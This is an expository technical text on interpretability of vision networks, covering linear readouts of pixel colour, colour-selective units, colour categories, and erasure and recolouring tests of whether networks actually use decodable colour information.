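With κ = 1, the weights are 0.4 for x₁ and −0.2 for x₂. The prediction is then 0.4y + 0.2n, which still contains some luminance. This also distorts the corrected pattern, which becomes (3, 1) and suggests that x₂ carries a third as much chroma as x₁. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, which applies the correction to brain scans, explains that this happens because the method measures each channel's covariance with the predicted target rather than the actual one. Every pixel's true colour is known, so a study can use the true colours instead of the predictions, which makes the pattern (1, 0) again for any penalty.

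Haufe and colleagues measured the problem in simulations with 64 channels, in which a strong distractor overlapped a weak signal. Without a penalty, a linear classifier's weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. A penalty on squared weights, as in ridge regression, raised the correlation to 0.76. The corrected patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. With or without a penalty, the classifiers put large weights on a group of channels that contained the distractor but no signal.

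A channel's weight also depends on its units, shrinking as the activations get larger. Standardising the channels makes their weights comparable, but each weight then describes the effect of a one-standard-deviation change, which may be tiny in the network's own units. Pattern values instead grow with the activations, because multiplying a channel by ten also multiplies its covariance with colour by ten.

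Dividing the covariance by the channel's standard deviation gives a correlation, which also depends on how much the channel varies for other reasons. Chroma affects the channels x₁ = y + n and y + 3n equally, but their correlations with y are 0.71 and 0.32. In the simulations, correlations recovered the true pattern less well (0.87) than covariances did. It is therefore worth reporting both the pattern in the network's own units and the share of each channel's variance that the pixel's colour explains.

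### Unique and shared contributions of layers

For whole layers, it is easier to compare scores than weights. Let R²(A) be the score of a readout from layer A alone, and R²(A, B) the score from both layers. The unique contribution of A is what the score loses when A is left out:

unique(A) = R²(A, B) − R²(B)

The shared contribution is

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A, B)

The earlier example predicted a chroma value from an early channel and a late channel that carries the object's usual colour. The early channel alone scored 0.91, the late channel alone 0.80, and both together 0.93. The early channel's unique contribution is therefore 0.13 and the late channel's is 0.02, while the remaining 0.78 is shared. Either channel could supply the shared part, although only the early one carries the pixel's own colour.

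The shared part can be negative. The channel x₁ scores 0.5 alone, x₂ scores 0 alone, and the two score 1 together. Their unique contributions are therefore 1 − 0 = 1 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the shared part is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5.

If three redundant layers each hold the colour perfectly, removing any one of them doesn't make the prediction worse, so each has a unique contribution of zero. But if ridge regression split the weight evenly among them, each layer's contribution map would still show a third of the image.

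Fitting a readout to every combination of layers reveals such cases. The five feature maps of ResNet-50 have 31 combinations, and fitting them all takes little extra work because the matrix Z'Z from the full fit already contains the matrix for each smaller combination. Each combination still needs its own λ and a score on new images. Averaging a layer's gain over all the orders in which the layers could be added then summarises its contribution in a single number, as in the experiment by Du and colleagues on DINOv3.

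### Measuring colour in single units

In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk looked for colour in individual units without fitting a readout. They showed VGG-19 and AlexNet the same images in colour and in greyscale, using about 3,000 photographs from one collection and 15,000 from another. They averaged each channel over all positions and images, and took the difference between the colour and greyscale averages. They counted a unit as colour-sensitive if this difference was more than two standard deviations of the differences in its layer.

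About 7.1% of units in every layer of VGG-19 passed this test. But the threshold adjusts to each layer, which makes a steady percentage likely. If the differences in a layer followed a bell curve around zero, 4.6% of units would pass however small the differences were. The average difference fell with depth, which is better evidence about how colour sensitivity changes. The test can also miss colour-sensitive units, since a unit that responds more to red things and less to blue things could have the same average response in colour and in greyscale.

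In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) studied VGG-M, a classifier with five convolutional layers. For each unit, they averaged up to 100 of the image patches that activate it most, then found the main direction in which the colours of this average patch vary. Their colour selectivity index is the angle between that direction and the grey axis, divided by 90 degrees. A unit that responds to a particular shape whatever its colour has a greyish average patch and an index near 0.

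A related index, which Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, used to compare VGG-type units with cells in the visual cortex, measures how much of a unit's response disappears in greyscale:

selectivity = 1 − (total activation on greyscale patches) / (total activation on colour patches)

The patches are again the ones the unit responds to most. If the total falls from 80 to 60, the index is 0.25. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) calls units above 0.25 highly colour-selective and units below 0.1 basically colour-blind.

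Bianco (2025), in *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, used a much stricter criterion. He tested units on handwritten digits in ten colours and called a unit colour-selective only if its response to the 1,000 images that activated it most fell by more than 75% when those images were in greyscale.

| Study | Units tested | Share that counted as colour-selective |
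|---|---|---|
| Engilberge and colleagues | VGG-19, every layer | About 7% |
| Rafegas and colleagues | VGG-M, first layer | 40% |
| Rafegas and colleagues | VGG-M, second layer | 30% |
| Rafegas and colleagues | VGG-M, deeper layers | About 20% |
| Bianco | ResNet-18, output features | 1.4% (7 of 512) |
| Bianco | Supervised vision transformers, output features | 15.5% to 37.3% |
| Bianco | DINOv2, output features | 8.9% to 12.1% |

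The percentages are not comparable between studies because each study uses its own definition and threshold. Within VGG-M, the fall from 40% to about 20% supports the view that later layers have fewer units devoted to colour, but it does not imply that colour becomes hard to read out.

Bianco also trained linear classifiers on the same features. ResNet-18 had only seven colour-selective units, but a classifier trained on its features named the digit's colour correctly 95.9% of the time when the ten colours were very different. Accuracy fell to 17.9% when neighbouring colours were almost indistinguishable, compared with 10% for guessing. On photographs of vehicles in 15 colours, ResNet-18 scored 54.6% and the four DINOv2 models scored 41.6% to 51.8%, although DINOv2 had a larger share of selective units. Bianco found that the supervised transformers had the most selective units and generally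 classified colour best, so the number of selective units is related to accuracy, but not closely enough for counting them to replace fitting a readout.

He then tried to make DINOv2 more sensitive to colour by taking the square root of the size of each activation in the non-selective units only. Average accuracy on the vehicle colours rose from 45.4% to 58.6%. The features are scaled to a total length of 1, so a typical activation in a 768-channel vector is about 0.04, and its square root is about 0.19. The change therefore made the non-selective activations larger relative to the selective ones. The gain in accuracy suggests that the non-selective units hold useful colour information, but the larger values may just have made the classifier easier to train, since it used gradient descent with a penalty on the weights.

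*Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) found that a convolutional version of CLIP gave broadly similar results to earlier classifiers, though it had slightly fewer colour-selective units than is usual in networks trained for object recognition. The hues these units preferred had a correlation of 0.965 with the hues in ImageNet. Some units responded to a colour whether it appeared in the background, in the lettering or as a written word. If a readout gave such a unit a positive weight for red, the word "red" printed in black on white could add a red tint to the prediction.

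Selectivity measurements also give a better way to colour feature maps. In *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023) take a map's hue from the average of the patches its channel prefers, its saturation from the selectivity index, and its brightness from the activation. A channel that only cancels luminance would appear grey, however large its readout weight. The maps show what strongly activates each channel, but they do not sum to a predicted image.

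### Colour mixed with shape

Many units respond to colour only in combination with something else. Engilberge and colleagues tested colour-sensitive units on 100 images, each filled with a single saturated hue. Most of these units had one or two preferred hues, but some did not respond at all, presumably because they also need a shape or texture. One unit in the last convolutional layer responded to yellow, and the photographs that activated it most strongly all showed yellow buses.

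Rafegas and Vanrell describe a similar change with depth. Early units respond to opposing pairs of colours, and those just beyond the first layer cover a wider range of single hues. Deeper units combine colour with shape, responding to car wheels, faces or an object surrounded by blue sky. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues cite work by Taylor and colleagues, who similarly found that convolutional networks process colour and form almost independently in early layers and increasingly mix them in later ones.

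A channel that mixes colour with object identity can be nearly useless to a linear readout on its own. Suppose a channel equals the pixel's chroma on buses and zero everywhere else. If buses cover 5% of pixels and chroma varies as much on buses as elsewhere, the channel's R² for chroma is only 0.05. But if the layer has a similar channel for every other kind of object, the sum of these channels equals the chroma at every pixel, so a linear readout recovers it perfectly even though no single channel represents colour alone.

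Measuring the colour response of such units requires changing the colour while keeping the shape. *Color for object recognition* does this for AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 by dividing the patches that most strongly activate a unit into areas of similar colour, then varying the hue and saturation of each area separately. This method would test a yellow-bus unit on buses in many colours, whereas the plain images of Engilberge and colleagues might have produced no response.

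The same issue arises in models of biological vision. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) notes that when a linear model learns to describe natural image patches with a few active variables, each variable still depends on colour, shape and illumination together. It conjectures that the brain may represent separate hues through large populations of neurons, which would explain why researchers have not found single neurons tuned to them.

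### Colour categories

A network may also represent colours in groups, much as people divide a continuous rainbow into red, yellow, green and blue. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, tested this with a frozen ResNet-18. They replaced its output layer and trained the new one to classify images of a single coloured word, using colours from a few narrow bands of hue. They then tested the classifier on every hue to find where its answer changed from one band to the next.

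If the network represented hue as a smooth continuum, these borders should move when the training bands move. De Vries and colleagues shifted the bands in small steps, using four to nine bands at a time, and about seven borders stayed roughly in place. The results overlapped by 74% with a simulation of fixed categories and by 48% with one in which the borders moved freely. They differed significantly from both, so the network does represent hue in categories, but not strictly.

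Ten people who matched colours in a similar task had category borders in largely the same places. A ResNet-18 trained on the same photographs to distinguish natural from man-made scenes did not divide the hues as people do, so the categories depend on the training task as well as the colours in the photographs.

Akbarinia (2025) extended the comparison to 28 frozen networks in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, training linear classifiers to find the odd colour among four images. The colour categories from networks trained on ImageNet matched people's for up to 76% of standard colour samples. With CLIP's image layers, the match reached 89%.

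The other 24 networks in the study shared an architecture and a set of images but had learned different tasks. Human-like categories appeared mainly in networks trained on semantic tasks such as recognising objects, and to a lesser extent in those trained on 3D tasks. They did not appear in networks trained to reproduce or denoise images. Both of those tasks require a network to preserve pixel colours, so a network can support good pixel prediction without having human-like categories. Akbarinia also found that networks with different categories may still represent the underlying range of colours similarly.

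A pixel readout can easily miss categories, because R² is forgiving of coarse colour. Suppose all pixels are equally saturated, their hues are spread evenly around the colour circle, and the activations reveal only which of seven equal segments a hue belongs to. Predicting the average colour of each segment gives

R² = (sin(π/7) / (π/7))² = 0.93

The readout would predict the same colour for all the greens in a segment and still explain 93% of the variance in chroma. A plot of predicted hue against true hue would show this, because the points would form seven flat steps instead of a straight line.

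### Features with no linear link to local colour

Much of what a classifier computes has little to do with the colour of a particular pixel. Rafegas and colleagues found that for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-M, the 100 images that most activated each one came from fewer than 40 of the 1,000 categories. Some units responded mainly to dog faces.

A channel that detects zebra stripes indicates that a pixel on a zebra is probably black or white, but not which. If the average of the two equals the average colour of all pixels, the channel has zero covariance with red, green and blue. Its pattern and its R² when used alone are then zero, and so is its weight, unless it helps to cancel something in another channel. The channel may still be one of the main reasons the network recognises zebras.

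Even a perfect pixel readout is insensitive to most of the ways a layer's activations can vary. The last stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, and the readout takes three weighted sums of them. The activations at a grid position can therefore change in at least 2,045 independent ways without changing that layer's contribution to the predicted colours.

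## Whether the network uses the colour that can be read out

The last layer of ResNet-50 is also insensitive to much of its input. It computes 1,000 category scores from 2,048 averaged activations, so those activations can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any score. If a photograph's colour were encoded only in those directions, a linear readout could recover it perfectly, but the colour would not affect the network's answer.

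A network uses the colour encoded in a layer if changing that colour, and as little else as possible, changes the network's output in the expected way. For example, ImageNet has a category for Granny Smith apples, which are green. If we edit a layer's activations for a red apple so that they encode green, and the Granny Smith score rises, the network uses the colour in that layer. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing information from activations, describes "use" as often vague and dependent on the application, but gives a necessary condition, that the output must share information with the property.

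### From decodable to used

The argument from a good readout to use has three steps:

1. A readout recovers the colour from a layer.
2. Later layers receive the same activations, so the colour is available to them.
3. The network's answers therefore depend on the colour.

The third step doesn't follow, because later layers don't necessarily use the information available to them. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed this for BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They removed one grammatical property at a time from the last layer's activations and checked whether BERT still predicted the right word. A linear probe identified a word's broad part of speech 92.3% of the time, and removing that information cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Another probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared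 with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Removing that information barely changed BERT's accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%.

Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it hurt performance. Six properties are too few to measure a correlation well, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to refute the third step.

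Neuroscientists have a similar debate about brain recordings. Some treat successful decoding as evidence that a brain area represents a property. Others object that an experimenter's classifier may extract a signal that no other part of the brain uses. The same objection applies when a classifier decodes colour from a monkey's visual cortex.

### An erasure test for colour

Elazar and colleagues' method can be adapted to colour. For the third stage of ResNet-50, which has a 14×14 grid and 1,024 channels, the steps would be:

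1. Run photographs through the network and pair the activations at each grid position with the average colour of the surrounding 16×16 pixels.
2. Find the directions that predict red, green and blue, and remove them from the activations at every position.
3. Fit a new readout to the edited activations and test it on other photographs. Its R² should be close to zero.
4. Let the later layers run on the edited activations and measure the classification accuracy.
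5. Repeat steps 2 and 4 with the same number of random directions, chosen to carry about as much variance as the colour directions.
6. Compare the two drops in accuracy.

The simplest way to remove a direction is to project it out. If w is a direction of length 1 and h is the vector of activations, then

h′ = h − (h·w)w

The comparison with random directions is necessary because almost any edit does some damage. The random directions should carry as much variance as the colour directions, because three chosen at random out of 1,024 carry only 0.3% of the variance on average. If the colour directions carried 5%, removing them would disturb the later layers much more than removing those three, whatever information they held.

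The opposite problem can arise when the readout uses standardised channels. Converting its weights back to the network's own units divides each one by the channel's standard deviation, which favours channels that barely vary. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, studied small models that process sequences of symbols and found a case where the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one. The model lost 0.02% of its accuracy when this direction was removed, but almost all of it when every direction a linear probe could use was removed.

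The edit also has to cover every path to the later layers. In ResNet-50, this means recording and editing the activations after a block's addition, because the colour could otherwise bypass the edit through the shortcut.

### Colour that survives the edit

The test means little without step 3, which is easy to skip. In one model that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, Jiang projected out the probe's direction and the model lost nearly a third of its accuracy. But a new probe fitted to the edited activations was still 100% accurate. The edit had disturbed the model without removing the information, so the drop in accuracy did not show that the model needed that information.

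A projection can spread colour to channels that had none. In the earlier example, x₁ outputs y + n and x₂ outputs n, where y is chroma and n is luminance. The best readout of chroma is x₁ − x₂. Projecting out the direction (1, −1)/√2 turns both channels into n + y/2, so x₂ now contains chroma. The old readout gives zero everywhere, but a newly fitted one has an R² of 0.2.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids this. Its starting point is that no linear readout can beat a constant guess if every channel has zero covariance with the target. Among the linear edits that achieve this, it uses the one that changes the activations least, measured by squared distance. The original paper deals mainly with categories, but it notes that the method also works for continuous targets such as RGB values if the error measure is squared error. The edit can be written as

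x′ = x − A(ŷ − ȳ)

where ŷ is the prediction of a least-squares readout without a penalty, ȳ is the mean colour, and A is the activation pattern, which describes how each channel changes with colour. In the example, A is (1, 0) and ŷ is y, so both channels become n. The chroma is gone and the luminance is intact. For red, green and blue together, LEACE removes at most three directions.

Elazar and colleagues used an older method, iterative nullspace projection, which fits a probe, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats until new probes fail. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with both methods. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent, which was 94.1 before any removal.

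| Property removed | Older method | Random, same number | LEACE | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With the older method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. It made 779 projections to remove grammatical relations from vectors of 768 numbers, which left little information of any kind. LEACE needed 41, and removing 41 random directions had little effect. LEACE's results are therefore much better evidence that BERT uses these properties, but the effects are smaller. Removing the broad part of speech reduced performance by 4 points with LEACE and 21 with the older method. Much of the difference is probably because the older method damaged other information,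 although it may also have destroyed traces of the property that LEACE leaves behind.

LEACE can leave several kinds of colour information in an image network:

- **Non-linear traces.** If u is red minus green, a channel that outputs |u| may have no covariance with u, so LEACE would not touch it. Later layers are non-linear and could combine it with other channels.
- **Colour within a category.** A channel might rise with redness on cars and fall with redness on birds. The two can cancel over the whole data set, although a readout fitted only to cars would recover their colour. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasure over all the data from erasure within each class for this kind of reason.
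- **Colour at neighbouring positions.** Receptive fields overlap, so the activations next to a red pixel may also encode its colour. A 3×3 convolution in a later layer could read it there. The new readout in step 3 should therefore also see the neighbouring positions.
- **The layout of colours.** Erasing a block's average colour leaves information about which side is red and which is blue. Erasing the colour of every pixel in the block is no solution in the last stage, where a block has more colour values than there are channels. LEACE might then have to remove every direction.

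Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues erased the broad part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. An image network might similarly infer yellow again after recognising a banana. To prevent this, *LEACE* erases the property at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits have changed. Erasing parts of speech this way in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69.

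### When erasing colour removes the object

Even a precise erasure can damage a network that does not use colour, because colour and object category are correlated. Suppose again that chroma y is the sum of an object's usual colour g, with variance 0.8, and an independent deviation d, with variance 0.2. One channel outputs y. Another recognises objects by shape, and its output happens to equal g. The later layers read only the second channel, so the network does not use the measured colour.

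LEACE removes y from both channels. The first becomes 0, and the second becomes g − 0.8y, which equals 0.2g − 0.8d. Its R² for g drops from 1 to 0.2, so the network would classify much worse even though it never used colour. Removing random directions for comparison would not reveal the mistake, because they have no special connection with the object's category.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, address this with an edit that removes the activations' covariance with one property and exactly preserves their covariance with the task's labels. This may do less harm when the later layers stay fixed, as they do here, but it does not bring back lost information. They prove that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty makes the same predictions after their edit as after LEACE.

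Elazar and colleagues tried to detect collateral damage by restoring the removed property. They added the correct part of speech to the edited activations, retrained the final step, and saw accuracy rise from 61.9% to 97.3%. They took such recoveries as evidence that losing the property was enough to explain the drop in accuracy. This control would fail in the colour example because, with y available again, the later layers could learn to add 0.8y to the second channel and recover g exactly. Accuracy would then return to normal even though the original network had never used y.

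### Recolouring the photograph

Changing the colours in the photograph avoids these problems, because the network then computes the activations itself. This test shows whether the output depends on colour, but not which layer's colour information matters.

Dosovitskiy and Brox give a small example in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, where recolouring an apple changed AlexNet's category scores. When they reconstructed the image from only the five highest scores, and then from all the others, the quality depended mainly on the others. Colour therefore affects many small scores for categories that the network does not choose. A study of whether the network uses colour should record how all the scores change, because the top answer can stay the same even when the scores change.

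Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, tested this on a larger scale. They further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on several collections of ordinary colour photographs, then tested it on three versions of new photographs: the original, a greyscale copy, and a copy with the red, green and blue channels switched. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

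| Collection | Original | Greyscale | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (10 kinds of animal and vehicle) | 88.1 | 80.6 | 73.5 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds) | 88.5 | 72.1 | 61.6 |
| Oxford-Flowers (102 kinds) | 97.4 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 77.4 | 31.0 | 17.6 |

Wrong colours reduced accuracy more than missing ones in every collection, which suggests that the network uses colour as evidence. The effect was much larger for birds and flowers than for broad categories. Networks trained from scratch depended on colour even more, and their accuracy on flowers fell from 92.0% to 16.9% in greyscale. Three other architectures gave similar results when trained from scratch, so the task seems to matter more than the architecture.

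Part of each drop may come from unfamiliarity, because the networks had trained only on natural colours. Singh and colleagues also trained a network on images with random colour changes and switched channels, then finished its training on ordinary photographs. On birds, it scored 71.5% with the original colours, 69.9% with switched colours and 45.4% in greyscale. This network hardly depends on which colour is which, but it still loses 26 points without colour. This may be because differences in hue reveal markings that are as bright as their surroundings. Switching the channels preserves most of these differences, whereas greyscale removes them.

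"The network uses colour" can mean that it uses the particular hue or only the contrast between hues. A pixel readout predicts the hue itself, so a drop in accuracy when the colour channels are switched is stronger evidence that the network uses the information the readout recovers than a drop on greyscale images.

### Changing colours inside the activations

An edit can also replace one colour with another, so that the later layers receive a plausible colour instead of none. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches in BERT, on sentences where the verb has to agree with a singular or plural subject. They scored each edit on completeness (how fully it changed the intended property) and selectivity (how little it changed another one). They measured both with separate probes trained on data in which the two properties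 were independent. At every layer, edits that switched singular to plural were more complete and more reliable overall than edits that removed the distinction. But no method was reliable at all layers. The task also involved only two properties with two values each.

Allakhverdov and colleagues have already shown that a linear map on SigLIP2's activations can swap red and blue in the decoded image. They restricted the map to rotations and reflections, which preserve the length of every vector, and required that applying it twice restore the original, as swapping two channels twice does. Such a map Q satisfies Q² = I, so it leaves some directions unchanged and reverses others. In an RGB image, a red–blue swap leaves green and red + blue unchanged and reverses red − blue. When they fitted an unrestricted linear map instead, its eigenvalues still clustered near 1 and −1, with a little noise,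 so the activations seem to follow the structure of the swap even without the restriction.

A second map multiplied blue by 0.9. Applying it repeatedly weakened blue further in the decoded image, as expected. Twelve applications would leave 0.9¹², or about 28%, of the original blue.

These results show how SigLIP2 arranges colour in its activations, but not that SigLIP2 uses it, because the images come from a decoder that Allakhverdov and colleagues trained. SigLIP2's own output measures how well an image matches a caption. Someone could apply the swap to the activations for a photograph of a red car, pass the edited activations through the rest of SigLIP2, and check whether "a blue car" now matches better than "a red car".

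The earlier experiment by Razavian and colleagues has the same limitation. They fitted linear regressions to predict gender, glasses and head pose from one late layer of AlexNet, then moved a face's activations along each regression's direction w:

f′ = f̃ + λw

where f̃ is the part of the activations at right angles to w, and λ sets the new position along it. To see the effect, they used their linear regression from activations to pixels. Moving along the gender direction changed the colours of the face, with dark patches like a beard at the male end. The glasses direction changed the area around the eyes, and the pose directions turned or tilted the head.

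Because the regression to pixels is also linear, moving along w adds a multiple of the same picture, whatever face is in the photograph. That picture is Wᵀw, where W holds the pixel weights. The results show that the directions for predicting gender overlap with those for predicting certain pixel colours. Razavian and colleagues warned that it is easy to read too much into the experiment. They did not run the edited activations through AlexNet's remaining layers, so they could not tell whether the network's category scores would change.

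### Results for and against use

The erasure test can have four outcomes:

| New readout after the edit | Accuracy compared with random directions | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Still recovers colour | Falls more | The network is sensitive to those directions, but may not need colour |
| Still recovers colour | No extra fall | No conclusion about use |
| Fails | Falls more | The network uses colour, or the edit damaged correlated information |
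| Fails | No extra fall | Evidence against use at this layer |

A colour swap can help to settle the third case. Take a photograph and a recoloured copy, and let ŷ and ŷ′ be the colours that the readout predicts from their activations. Then move the original activations by just the difference that the readout detects:

x′ = x + A(ŷ′ − ŷ)

A is best estimated from pairs of photographs that differ only in colour, because an edit based on ordinary photographs could add grass texture along with green.

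Let Δ_photo be the change in the category scores when the network sees the recoloured photograph, and Δ_edit the change when only the activations move. The share of the effect that the edit reproduces is

s = Σ Δ_edit·Δ_photo / Σ ‖Δ_photo‖²

Suppose painting a red apple green raises the Granny Smith score by 4 and lowers the pomegranate score by 2, while the edit raises the first by 3 and lowers the second by 1. Then s is (12 + 2)/20, or 0.7. If s were that high over many photographs and near zero for random edits of the same size, that would be strong evidence that later layers use the colour the readout recovers. The edit is informative only because it is limited to the readout's directions, since replacing all of the layer's activations with those from the recoloured photograph would always make s equal 1.

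If recolouring the photograph changes the scores but s is close to zero, the network uses colour in a form that the readout does not capture, or the edit imitates recolouring poorly. The second explanation is plausible in late layers, because Sun's linear imitation of hue rotation worked poorly at the deepest point tested in ResNet-50.

The best evidence that the network does not use colour would be an erasure after which neither a linear nor a non-linear readout recovers colour, with no extra loss of accuracy and an s near zero. The test needs photographs where colour could matter and a separate score for each category. Unchanged accuracy on cars means little, because their shape is enough to identify them, and a large effect on lemons and limes could disappear in an average over 1,000 categories. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT, its accuracy at predicting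 hidden words fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns.

A negative result also applies only to the layer tested. In the hidden-word task, removing phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers did lower its accuracy slightly. An image network may likewise use yellow early on to help detect a lemon, then carry the colour forward even though no later layer uses it.
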